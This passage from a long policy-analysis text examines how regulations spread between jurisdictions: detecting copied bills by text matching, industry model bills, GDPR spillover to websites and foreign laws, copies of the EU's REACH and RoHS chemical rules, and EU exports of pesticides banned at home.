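| State B | shall | report | a | serious | safety | defect | to | the | department | within | ten | days |
| Running score | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 |

The final score is 25. In practice, Linder and colleagues subtracted fewer points for the later gaps in a run, so that one long insertion would not hide a match.

Suppose State C's law reads, "Within ten days, manufacturers must notify the agency of any serious defect." This clause imposes the same duty as State A's, but their best alignment is "within ten days", which scores 9. The method misses borrowing when a legislature rewrites the idea in its own words.

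Text matching can also find similarities that mean little. Linder and colleagues compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones, and the average score across about 225 million pairs was 21.8, not far below the 25 in the example. Bills share a lot of routine legal language. To allow for this, they compared each matching passage with a random sample of 1,000 others and lowered the scores of passages made of common phrases.

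Linder and colleagues checked their scores against lists of related bills kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Pairs scoring above 100, which requires at least 34 matching words, were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence of shared text, but a low score does not rule out copying. Where whole passages differ, small distinctive details can be a clue, such as the 10^26 computing threshold that several state AI laws share.

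A legislature may also have no choice about the wording. Federal law, for instance, requires states that adopt California's car exhaust limits to copy them exactly.

### Model bills

Sometimes two states have the same text because a third party wrote it for both. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of "model bills", which companies, industry groups and think tanks draft for legislators to introduce.

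The two newspapers compared nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress with known model bills. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied, of which more than 2,100 had become law. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. The true number of copied bills is higher, because the newspapers' method detected only near-verbatim copying. Separately, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases and traced the origin of the wording in dozens of them. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tool the Center built that let reporters search other states' bills for a passage from one bill.

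One model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group. It requires people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from compensation trusts before they can sue a company. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states starting in 2012, and 12 states enacted it. A lawyer who co-chaired an ALEC task force testified for it in at least 13 states, and in several of them nobody told lawmakers about his ALEC role.

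Two states can enact ALEC's text without either copying the other, for example because a lobbyist promoted it in both. An event-history model would still show adoption in one state followed by adoption in similar states, and text matching would show the same words in both, so researchers could mistake this for copying between the states.

Legislators do not always know that a bill is a copy. The newspapers interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills. Half knew what they had sponsored, while 20 did not know where the bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 such bills and was surprised to learn this. Learning and emulation both require lawmakers to look at what another government did, but Murt was reading short memos from colleagues that left out the bills' text and authors.

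### Copied text and working rules

The most successful model bill in the investigation was "Right to Try", which gives terminally ill patients access to experimental drugs. It passed in 41 states, and Congress enacted a version in 2018. But the law changed little, because patients had been able to get such drugs through a federal programme since the 1970s, and the Food and Drug Administration approved more than 90% of requests.

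Safety rules can also fail when a government copies the duties but does not fund enforcement. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. Poorer countries signed without the money to implement them. Simmons and colleagues suggest that this need not be bad faith, since a government may sincerely accept a norm it cannot yet afford.

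A copied safety law can require firms to test products and report accidents, but the regulator also needs inspectors, laboratories and a budget, which the legislature has to provide separately. Even with funding, Linder and colleagues note, officials and courts in different states will apply the same words differently.

Weak enforcement also undermines the lobbying channel. An exporter gains from a home law only if its rivals comply. If nobody inspects them, they can keep selling the cheaper product, and y stays close to x. An exporter that understands this has reason to lobby for the regulator's budget as well as for the law.

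Studies that record only the year a law was adopted treat enforced and unenforced laws alike. To learn whether copying a law changed firms' conduct, a researcher would also need to know how many staff the regulator had, how often it inspected firms and what penalties it imposed, and then compare products from before and after the law at firms that sell only in that country.

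## Data protection after the GDPR

Because researchers can load the same website from several countries and compare the privacy policies it shows, data protection is one of the best-measured cases of a rule spreading abroad. The measured effect is smaller than expected from the announcements of 2018.

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive and took effect on 25 May 2018. A business may collect or use personal data only if it has a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that it can defend before a regulator. Consent is valid only if the business has clearly described every intended use, and the person can withdraw it at any time. People can also demand a copy of their data, have it corrected, take it to a competitor, or have it deleted once it is no longer needed. National authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever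 is higher. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for cookies, the small files that let a website or an advertiser recognise a returning device, unless the website strictly needs them.

A business with an office in the EU must follow the GDPR for the data it handles in connection with that office, wherever the people concerned live. A business without one must follow it when it targets people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) used these rules to group websites by their own location and that of their visitors. The GDPR does not apply when both are outside the EU, so only changes in that group can be evidence that the rules spread beyond their legal scope.

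### Copies of the law

*172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) reports that 172 countries had a data privacy law by March 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts jurisdictions instead of countries and lists 179 out of 240 with such a law (*Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*).

The GDPR cannot have caused most of these laws. Sweden passed the first in 1973. At Greenleaf's rate of 5.4 new countries a year, fewer than thirty have passed a law since 2020, so more than 140 already had one. That rate is higher than the average of 3.3 a year since 1973, but the average includes decades when few governments regulated data. Greenleaf and Bertil Cottier counted 62 new laws between 2010 and 2019, or about six a year. Adoption has been no faster since 2020 than in the decade before, partly because fewer countries are left.

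The content of the laws is better evidence of European influence. In 2012, Greenleaf checked about thirty laws from outside Europe for ten features typical of European data protection, and found that the average law had about seven. Those legislatures were following the 1995 directive and other European models, years before the GDPR. Many countries have since updated their laws, and in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concluded for the first time that revisions matter more than new laws. In December 2024, for example, Albania's parliament replaced a 2008 law with one that, according to the think tank CEPA, explicitly states its alignment with the GDPR. Conditionality is strongest for candidates for EU membership, such as Albania, because they must adopt EU law to join.

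For countries with no prospect of joining the EU, the main incentive to adopt similar rules is an adequacy decision from the European Commission. Without one, each company that sends personal data there from the EU has to arrange its own safeguards, usually by signing a standard EU contract with every recipient. An adequacy decision saves money across the country's economy, but the government can obtain one only by satisfying the Commission that its law protects personal data adequately.

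The EU's Court of Justice requires a country's data protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own before the European Commission can recognise it as adequate, and the court can strike down the Commission's decisions. In 2020 it struck down the decision on Privacy Shield, an arrangement covering transfers of personal data to the United States. By early 2026 the Commission had recognised fewer than twenty jurisdictions, so most countries with a privacy law did not have this recognition.

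Japan went through the process as follows:

1. In 2015 Japan's parliament revised the data protection law it had passed in 2003 and created an independent regulator.
2. In January 2017 the European Commission named Japan and South Korea as its first candidates for new adequacy decisions.
3. Officials from both sides compared the laws and identified gaps. Japanese law did not class trade union membership or sexual orientation as sensitive data, and it gave people no right to see data that a company would delete within six months.
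4. In 2018 the Japanese regulator closed these gaps with binding Supplementary Rules, which applied only to data arriving from the EU.
5. The Commission published a draft decision in September 2018, consulted the EU's data protection authorities and adopted the decision in January 2019. Japan recognised the EU's protection as adequate at the same time.
6. The Commission reviews the decision periodically and completed its first review in 2023.

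The Supplementary Rules required Japanese companies to protect Europeans' data better than Japanese customers' data. This was the legal equivalent of a firm making a special version of its product for a strict market. A later revision of Japan's data protection law, in force since 2022, gave everyone in Japan rights over data that companies keep for less than six months.

Japan had passed and revised a privacy law before the Commission made the country a priority, so the prospect of adequacy probably affected the details of its rules more than the decision to regulate. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019) describes adequacy talks as collaborative and disputes the common view that the EU imposes its law through market power. The talks with Japan fit that description in form, since recognition was mutual, but only the EU required the other side to add missing protections.

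EU politicians wanted other countries to copy the law. When the GDPR took effect, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, said, "We want to set the global standard" (ITIF, *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, 2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of EU technology rules, objects that these rules spread without regard for local conditions and without giving the people affected a democratic say. The point about local conditions is reasonable, particularly for countries with small regulators. The democratic objection applies less to legislative copying than to firms' global product design, because a national legislature has to pass a copied law.

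### Whether the copies changed websites

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, provide a rare check on what copied laws do. They set up identical computers in ten countries and had each load two lists of 525 websites, one popular worldwide and the other popular under the country's own domain, such as .de for Germany. They kept each site open for 60 seconds without clicking on anything and counted connections to trackers, which are outside companies that provide advertising, visitor statistics or social media features.

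Brazil's law, like the GDPR, requires websites to ask before tracking visitors. Even so, more than 90% of the local Brazilian sites contacted at least one tracker before the visitor had agreed, compared with 44.6% of the German ones. South Korea also requires prior consent, but about 76% of its local sites contacted a tracker, and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner asking for permission. Korean sites contacted few trackers on average, about as few as Spanish sites, so the law may have had some effect, or the local advertising industry may work differently.

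Differences in enforcement may explain the gap between Brazil and Germany. By March 2026, authorities in the EU had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, to companies for using personal data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil's authority has mostly punished failures such as mishandled data breaches, and most of the first organisations it punished were public bodies. Yu and colleagues studied only ten countries, so they cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of other national differences. Still, their results fit the earlier point that copying a law's text does not create a working regulator.

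### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

In May 2018, days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main user rights to its consumer customers worldwide. These customers could see, correct and delete the data Microsoft held about them, or move it to another service. Microsoft had no duty to offer this outside the EU. It had already built the tools for Europeans, so letting customers elsewhere use them probably cost little.

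Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have covered them even in Kenya or Australia. In April 2018 Reuters reported that Facebook would move about 1.5 billion of these users, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to terms with its American company. Frankenreiter notes that some commentators saw this mainly as a way to rule out European enforcement on these users' behalf. On Peukert and colleagues' grid, the change moved them from a group the GDPR covers to the one group it does not cover.

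Facebook's new privacy policy applied worldwide, so users in Kenya got roughly the same text as users in France, but European authorities could no longer enforce it for the Kenyan users. A privacy policy still has some legal weight, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own. The alleged misconduct that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 included its automatic use of facial recognition on Americans.

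The move also shows how easily a company can put customers under different legal terms, since Facebook needed only a second contract to do it. Other companies used separate privacy policies. On 22 May 2018 Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. The European text suggests that Amazon stopped tracking whether Europeans opened its emails. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, published a new policy on its German site in April 2018, while its American policy stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2020. Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers.

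### Measuring the trackers

These examples cannot show what most websites did. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using an archive that loads home pages about twice a month. A typical page fetches material such as advertisements, videos or visitor counters from other companies' servers, and each request can give those companies information about the visitor. On average, a page contacted 15.6 outside domains, 6.7 of which responded with a cookie.

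To estimate the GDPR's immediate effect, researchers compared each website with itself and measured the jump in late May 2018, allowing for separate trends before and after that date.

| Website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
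| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row covers about 62% of the websites. Its drop of 2.2% amounts to one fewer outside domain for every three sites. The drop was temporary, and by November 2018 these websites contacted more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had returned to its old level by October, while cookie use on the other websites in the grid stayed lower.

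Peukert and colleagues had no control group, because the law could have affected websites everywhere. They examined one rival explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018 over the misuse of Facebook data, and found that requests to Facebook fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. Suppliers that disclosed collecting personal data also lost about 6% of their requests, as one would expect if websites were reacting to a privacy law.

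The drop in trackers outside the law's reach may still not reflect global product design. In 2018 it was unclear when a foreign website "targeted" Europeans, and regulators had issued little guidance. Some site owners may have removed trackers in case the law applied to them, then restored them when no penalty came. That would explain the quick reversal better than a wish to save the cost of two versions.

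*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) also found little spillover. In its main comparison, the GDPR reduced the number of trackers by about 3.9. In a stricter comparison, between EU users on EU websites and US users on non-EU websites, who were the least exposed to the law, the reduction was 2.9. If the GDPR had also reduced tracking among the less exposed groups, the main comparison should have given the smaller estimate.

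Yu and colleagues observed differentiation directly by visiting the same popular sites from every country. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere contacted an average of 4.8 trackers when the visitor was in Germany or Spain and 9.7 when the visitor was elsewhere. The average for California was 11.7. They conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people inside the EU.

Cookie banners spread further than reductions in tracking. About 74% of the popular sites showed one to a visitor in Germany, and 28% showed one in all ten countries, or roughly 38% of the sites with a German banner. Some of these sites were probably obeying local laws, since nearly all privacy laws require some form of notice. But the eight non-EU countries have different laws, and the share of sites with banners was similar in all of them, between 37% and 46%. This suggests that many operators used one standard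 setting outside the EU.

### Reading the privacy policies

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2019) compared versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the law. It found that companies had rewritten their policies extensively both inside and outside the EU, with the largest changes at EU-based websites.

Frankenreiter showed that a longer privacy policy does not necessarily give Americans more rights. He collected the policies of 693 websites, about half of them American, every week from November 2017 to October 2019. The American policies grew by an average of 16.7% between April and July 2018, and the European ones by 59.6%. He and a colleague then coded 150 of the American policies against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data deleted, and recorded whether each provision covered everyone or only Europeans.

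By October 2018, 34.7% of these American websites met more than half of the requirements for their European visitors, but only 6.7% did so for Americans. The sites scored an average of 2.98 out of nine for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Ten sites reduced the protection they offered Americans. Dating and adult sites were much more likely than others to extend the new rights to everyone, which suggests that firms did so where customers care most about privacy.

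Marotta-Wurgler and Davis reached a more optimistic result in *Filling the Void* (2024). They coded the policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR and found that 75% used the same policy on their American and European websites. They read this as consistent with firms avoiding the cost of following different standards, and found that fear of EU penalties explained the pattern poorly. In the interview with NYU Law, Marotta-Wurgler added that firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide.

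A physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of spillover in their data. She suggested that European colleagues and in-house lawyers persuade the American side of a firm to take the law seriously. The reason may also be legal, because the GDPR covers data that a business handles in connection with an EU office. A firm with such an office therefore has more reason to worry that the law protects its American customers too. Frankenreiter thinks the Court of Justice is unlikely to interpret the law that broadly. The weak evidence for fear of penalties also counts against the legal explanation.

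### Why the results differ

A firm can give everyone the same privacy policy but grant them different rights. In 2018, for example, the American policy of the image-sharing site Pinterest listed rights to see, correct and delete data, but only for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbouring countries). A researcher who compared only the wording of policies would miss this difference, so the rights given to each group of users need to be coded as well.

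Policies can also be uniformly weak. In Frankenreiter's sample, 58 of the 150 American websites gave Europeans more rights than Americans. The other 92 (61%) promised both groups the same rights, not far from Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's 75%. But because the average American score was so low, many of these sites must have promised little to anyone. The samples also differ, as Frankenreiter took the most visited websites in the United States, while Marotta-Wurgler and Davis chose firms that served both markets.

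Trackers are different because they earn money. A website loses almost nothing in the lax market by rewriting its policy for everyone, but it loses revenue on every visit if it removes advertising trackers there. Under the decision rule this usually favours two versions, because a website can detect a visitor's country and load different trackers. Banners annoy visitors but do not stop a site from tracking people who haven't answered. The popular sites with a banner still contacted 7.6 trackers on average, compared with 9.6 for those without.

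The results look more consistent if one divides the effect outside the GDPR's reach by the effect inside it.

| Outcome | Inside the GDPR's reach | Outside it | Outside as a share of inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in outside domains contacted (Peukert and colleagues) | 7.6% | 2.2% | 29% |
| Drop in domains setting cookies (Peukert and colleagues) | 10.4% | 3.1% | 30% |
| American sites meeting more than half of nine requirements (Frankenreiter) | 34.7% | 6.7% | 19% |
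| Popular sites with a cookie banner (Yu and colleagues) | 74%, in Germany | 28%, in all ten countries | 38% |

The rows measure different things on different websites, so their similarity is partly luck. They still suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of the visible reaction to the GDPR reached people it did not protect. For trackers, that share shrank within months.

### Which predictions held

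Most websites don't treat visitors alike where no law requires it, so global product design was not the main way the GDPR's rules spread. The large and lasting reductions in tracking occurred where the GDPR applies, so they result from compliance, including by foreign firms the law covers. Product design did change the promises of some very large companies and the appearance of many websites. It reached many people through a few firms, which can reverse the changes.

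Legislative copying reached far more countries and gave people rights that a company cannot withdraw. It fits the prediction on timing, since in Brazil and South Korea the duty to ask for consent comes from national law, whatever websites do in practice. Its weakness is enforcement. An American using Microsoft's services has only the company's promise, but may get more practical help with a request to delete data than a Brazilian, who has a legal right not to be tracked without consent.

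The EU may soon provide the missing test of what happens when the original rule is loosened. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, allow some cookies without consent, and require companies to report only the more serious data breaches. It also proposed making it easier to train AI on personal data, after developers had blamed the GDPR for delayed releases in Europe. These changes need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The EU has separately adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border enforcement from 2027.

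Part of the pressure for reform is economic. In *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, credits the GDPR with influencing privacy standards worldwide but concludes that it has hurt the EU's own trade and productivity, and recommends revising it. If the EU does relax the rules, Microsoft could cut back the rights it offers in Ohio the same day. Albania's law would stay the same until its parliament changed it, and its government would have to consider whether to keep a law stricter than the EU's.

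## Chemicals: REACH and the limits on hazardous substances

The EU's 2006 REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) requires companies to supply safety data on a chemical before they sell it. The EU's RoHS directive (Restriction of Hazardous Substances) limits how much lead and a few other substances electronic goods may contain. Governments outside the EU have copied both, but RoHS also changed what manufacturers sell in places that never copied it.

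### What REACH requires

Before REACH, European regulators usually had to show that a chemical already on the market was dangerous before they could restrict it. REACH moved that burden to industry, under the slogan "no data, no market":

1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year registers it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. Larger volumes require more data. From ten tonnes a year, the company must also assess the substance's risks.
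2. Companies registering the same substance share test results and costs, which also spares laboratory animals.
3. ECHA and national authorities check the files and can demand more tests.
4. For the most hazardous substances, the EU can require companies to get permission for each use, or can restrict the substance directly.

REACH took effect in 2007, and the last registration deadline, for the smallest volumes, passed in 2018. The European Commission expected REACH to cost companies €2.3 billion over 11 years, according to Heyen (2012), in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*, while industry-funded studies put the cost as high as €10 billion. A later study estimated that the first round of registrations alone cost €2.1 billion.

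An American producer that sells a solvent in Europe needs a registration there, usually through its importer or a European representative. This satisfies the strict market's rules but doesn't change the solvent the producer ships to Ohio.

### Three copies of REACH

South Korea passed its own chemicals law, commonly called K-REACH, in 2013. Pasquier (2022), in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, cites research by the political scientist Katja Biedenkopf, who found that many parts of the Korean law use REACH's concepts and language. As in the EU, companies must register existing chemicals from one tonne a year. Korea set a stricter threshold of 0.1 tonnes for new chemicals, but raised it to the EU's one tonne from 2025 after industry complained.

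Turkey's 2017 regulation follows REACH in most details, including the forums where companies share data. Before that, Turkey asked companies only for hazard information they already had, and only for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes a year. Turkey has a customs union with the EU and is a candidate for membership, so it is under strong pressure to align its product rules (conditionality).

Britain copied the most and has had perhaps the most trouble. When it left the EU's single market, it kept the text of REACH as domestic law and gave ECHA's role to its own Health and Safety Executive. It could not keep ECHA's database, and the test results behind the registrations belong to the companies that paid for them. British companies therefore have to obtain the rights to the data and submit it again, which the government estimated would cost roughly £2 billion. Many that used to buy from a registered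 EU supplier also became importers and had to register chemicals themselves.

| | South Korea | Turkey | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it took over | Registration before sale, with the burden on companies | Nearly the whole system | The whole text |
| What it changed | A stricter threshold for new chemicals, until 2025 | Its own registry and a later timetable | The regulator and database; it now decides on new restrictions separately |
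| Deadline for the smallest volumes | 2030 | 2030, after a postponement | 2031, under a postponement proposed in 2025 |

All three governments are still waiting for much of the data, because companies need years to fill a registry after a legislature copies the registration requirement.

Other countries adopted less of REACH. Japan kept its distinction between new and existing chemicals and did not make industry responsible for assessing risks. China required companies to notify the authorities of new chemicals from 2010 and tightened the system in 2021, but did not require registration of all existing chemicals when Pasquier was writing. He suggests that countries with a weaker tradition of environmental enforcement, such as Korea and Taiwan, had more reason to adopt the whole REACH approach.

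The new laws passed soon after REACH are consistent with European influence, as Pasquier also argues, but timing can be misleading. He treats Canada's 2006 chemicals plan as a response to REACH, although Heyen notes that Canada had decided in 1999 to review the roughly 23,000 chemicals then in commerce. Korea was also already moving towards stricter rules. The wording it borrowed from REACH is better evidence of influence, and Biedenkopf attributed the borrowing to export interests, learning and domestic politics. Even without REACH, Korea would probably have tightened its law, but it might not have required companies to register nearly all chemicals.

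### How far REACH shaped the American reform

The United States had regulated industrial chemicals since 1976 under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical but only had to submit data they already had, which discouraged testing. Only about 15% of new chemicals came with health and safety data. Congress reformed the law in 2016.

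In *From Brussels with Love* (2009), the legal scholar Joanne Scott found that REACH's influence in the United States was mainly in the states, where campaigners and legislators who already wanted stricter rules used the European law as an example and a source of information. California and Maine both passed chemicals laws in 2008. California's law requires its regulator to use, as far as feasible, what other governments have already learned in setting priorities among chemicals, partly to save money. Scott's account fits emulation and learning better than market pressure, because Americans chose to use REACH without compulsion from Brussels.

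Heyen found no evidence that American chemical producers lobbied at home for stricter rules, which is how market pressure works in Vogel's original California effect. The news service ENDS Europe quoted the chief executive of the Soap and Detergent Association as saying "don't do what Europe did", and the main industry group, the American Chemistry Council, wanted the EPA to concentrate on selected chemicals. Heyen concluded that the business case was too weak.

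His figures help to explain this. American chemical production was worth €584 billion in 2010. About 6% of it went to the EU, and about half of those exports fell under REACH, so the law affected roughly 3% of output. Also, an exporter that has registered a solvent in Europe, unlike one that has redesigned its product, still sells the same solvent at home at no extra cost. It therefore has no disadvantage at home for a similar law to remove, although such a law might still burden its rivals.

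Pasquier, who takes the 2016 US reform into account, gives REACH much more credit. He argues that once industry had accepted registration as a global standard, REACH triggered a series of legal changes among the EU's trading partners, including that reform.

The text of the 2016 Act supports a smaller claim. Congress required the EPA to review existing chemicals and to decide on the safety of each new chemical before sale, and made it easier for the agency to order tests. Congress did not require companies to register every chemical with a minimum set of data. The EPA chooses priorities and carries out the evaluations, which is close to what the industry had asked for and resembles Canada's system more than Europe's. Senator David Vitter of Louisiana, who became one of the main sponsors of the compromise, had earlier called a law modelled on REACH unacceptable.

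REACH probably affected the reform indirectly, by encouraging state laws that industry then wanted Congress to override. The 2016 Act limits the states' power to regulate chemicals that the EPA is evaluating or has dealt with. Siegmann and Anderljung expected European-style rules to reach Washington through the states. Pressure for reform did come through the states, but Congress mostly did not adopt the European rule.

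### Reusing Europe's test data

REACH also affects other countries through the data it generates, even if no legislature copies it and no manufacturer changes a product. In *Jumping the Pond*, Sachs (2009) predicted that European disclosures would end what he called a drought of data on chemical toxicity in the United States.

Companies can reuse the data in other countries because governments already agree on how to test. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires each member to accept safety tests done in another member if the laboratory followed the shared methods and quality rules. A company that tests a solvent for registration in Europe can use the same study in Korea. ECHA also publishes summaries of the studies, which any regulator or campaigner can read for free, but a rival that wants to rely on a full study usually has to buy permission from its owners.

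Ownership of the data limits the benefit, as the British case shows. The EPA had a related problem in 2018, when it drafted a safety evaluation of Pigment Violet 29, a colouring for paint and plastics. The draft relied heavily on studies that companies had produced for REACH, and the owners claimed the full reports were confidential. The EPA published them, with parts blacked out, after campaigners objected.

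Data also don't protect anyone until someone acts on them, but they last longer than a company's voluntary policy. If the EU weakened REACH, foreign regulators could still use the finished studies.

### Why one limit on lead reached most electronics

RoHS has applied since July 2006. It originally covered lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium (a toxic form of chromium used in coatings) and two families of flame retardants. The EU later added four phthalates, which make plastics flexible. The limit is 0.1% by weight, or 0.01% for cadmium, in each "homogeneous material", meaning one that cannot be mechanically separated into different materials.

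That definition makes the rule strict. Suppose a 50-gram device contains one 0.02-gram joint of traditional solder, which is 37% lead. The lead makes up about 0.015% of the device, which would be well under the limit. But the limit applies to the solder by itself, which contains 370 times the permitted share. A manufacturer therefore has to control every joint, coating and cable, most of which come from suppliers.

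In 2001, before RoHS existed, Dutch authorities stopped about 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles because their cables contained more cadmium than Dutch law allowed. The mistake was expensive for Sony, which then set up a programme to check its suppliers.

Making two versions is expensive. The usual lead-free solder melts at about 217°C, against 183°C for traditional solder, so circuit boards and components have to withstand more heat. A factory that uses both risks contaminating one with the other and needs separate stocks and records. Suppliers at every level face the same choice. A company that makes capacitors sells the same part to hundreds of manufacturers, many of which export to Europe, and is reluctant to keep making a leaded version for the rest. In the earlier decision rule, D is large at every level of the supply chain, and x, the extra cost or lost sales from using the compliant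 part elsewhere, is usually small.

RoHS does not cover aircraft and military electronics, and many makers of this equipment wanted to keep leaded solder because they had decades of evidence of its reliability. As suppliers changed their standard components, leaded versions became harder to buy, and some of these companies paid specialists to strip the new lead-free coating from parts and replace it with tin and lead. A shared supply chain can explain this change, but demand from these customers cannot, because they spent money to reverse it.

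Limits on content do not always lead firms to make a single product, however. PRovoke Media's *U.S. companies ponder response as Brussels expands its global influence* reports the investigative journalist Mark Schapiro's finding that, when the EU tightened its rules on cosmetics ingredients, some companies ran separate production lines for Europe and America, while others adopted the European standard throughout. A cosmetics company can change a recipe more easily than an electronics company can reorganise its suppliers, so D is lower for cosmetics.

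### California's reference and China's labels

California's legislature copied RoHS by referring to it in state law. The Electronic Waste Recycling Act of 2003 requires the state's regulator to ban the sale of an electronic device if the EU directive would ban it because of its heavy metals. The ban has applied since 2007, but only to four heavy metals in devices with screens larger than four inches, such as televisions and laptops.

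The Act refers to the directive as later amended, so EU decisions can change California law. If the EU exempts a use of lead, California's ban no longer covers it either, whereas an ordinary copy of the directive would still ban it. California passed the Act three years before the European limits took effect, so its legislators were not responding to exporters that had already changed their products.

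China issued its own rules in 2006 with the same six substances and limits, but at first it required only disclosure. From March 2007, manufacturers selling in China had to label products with a table showing which parts contained the substances, and with the number of years the product could be used safely. The limits applied only to products listed in a government catalogue. The first catalogue, covering twelve types of product such as refrigerators and mobile phones, took effect in 2019.

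For twelve years, Chinese law required phones sold in the country to carry a label but not to be low in lead. Any phone that met the limits in those years did so because its maker used the same parts as in its European phones or had other reasons. Once the catalogue took effect, the limits also applied to Chinese manufacturers that sold only at home, whose products the law was most likely to change.

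### Banned in European fields, made in Europe for export

Pesticides are the strongest counter-example to the idea that strict European rules raise standards elsewhere. The EU bans the use of many pesticides on its own farms but lets companies keep making them for export. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a UN treaty, and the EU law that applies it, the exporting company notifies ECHA of the product, its use and the expected quantity, and ECHA informs the importing country's government. For certain chemicals, that government must also consent.

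Unearthed, for *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025), and Public Eye, for *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, obtained these notices through freedom of information requests. Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace UK, and Public Eye is a Swiss campaign group, but the figures come from the companies' own forms.

| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned pesticides notified for export | 81,600 tonnes | about 122,000 tonnes |
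| Number of banned substances | 41 | 75 |
| Notified from Germany | about 8,000 tonnes | over 50,000 tonnes |

Britain, then an EU member, accounted for nearly 40% of the 2018 total, so exports from the remaining members more than doubled. In 2024, 58% of the weight was destined for low- and middle-income countries, although the United States was the largest importer. The chemicals included nearly 20,000 tonnes of products containing glufosinate, a weedkiller that the EU classifies as toxic to reproduction, and 427 tonnes of insecticides based on chlorpyrifos, which the EU banned in 2020 over harm to children's developing brains.

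Public Eye calls much of the increase "mechanical", because each new EU ban requires companies to notify exports of a product they were already selling abroad. The notices also record planned exports, not actual shipments, and one large company told Unearthed that it had shipped well below its authorised amount. The increase therefore does not mean that European factories ship 50% more pesticide. The figures are better evidence that exports continue after the EU bans a pesticide's use than that the trade is growing quickly.

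The manufacturers reply that farms elsewhere face different pests and climates, that countries such as Canada and Japan permit some of the same products, and that importing governments should decide for themselves. This argument is reasonable for countries with strong regulators but weaker where nobody enforces the safety instructions. Workers in South African vineyards told Unearthed that they had sprayed cyanamide without any training. EU farmers have not been allowed to use the chemical since 2008.

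In 2020 the European Commission promised to stop companies from producing banned chemicals for export, and it planned a proposal for 2023. It abandoned the plan in late June 2026, as it confirmed to the Danish outlet Danwatch and, according to foodwatch's *EU Commission abandons ban on exports of non-approved pesticides* (2026), in a letter to that campaign group. In its statement, which PAN Europe's *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports* reproduces in full, the Commission argues that importers would buy "the same or worse" pesticides from other suppliers and that only European companies would suffer. It intends to work with importing countries and enforce the existing notice system better. The Commission has never published the impact assessment it began in 2023, so outsiders cannot check how many buyers would switch suppliers. In December 2026, Euronews' *EU exports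 of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026) still gave the 2024 export volume as the current figure.

National bans provide some evidence on whether production moves. France banned such exports in 2022, and Syngenta, a Swiss-based manufacturer, moved part of its activity from France to Germany. The French law did not cover undiluted ingredients, and the authorities approved exports of about 5,400 tonnes of them in 2024. Parliament has since passed a law to close this gap, due to take effect in 2026. Belgium began its own ban in 2025. A company can get around a national ban by sending goods to another EU country and exporting them from there, because EU law does not treat them as exports until they leave the Union. This supports the Commission's point that companies relocate, but it is also why Denmark and the Netherlands want an EU-wide ban, which would close that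 route.

RoHS limits the lead in a product's solder, which goes wherever the product goes. A duty to register a chemical requires a filing in Helsinki, and a ban on spraying a pesticide restricts what farmers do in their fields. Neither rule changes the chemical itself, so the manufacturer can ship it to a country without those rules and does not have to make a second version. D, the cost of differentiation that spread RoHS, is therefore zero and gives the manufacturer no reason to stop exporting.

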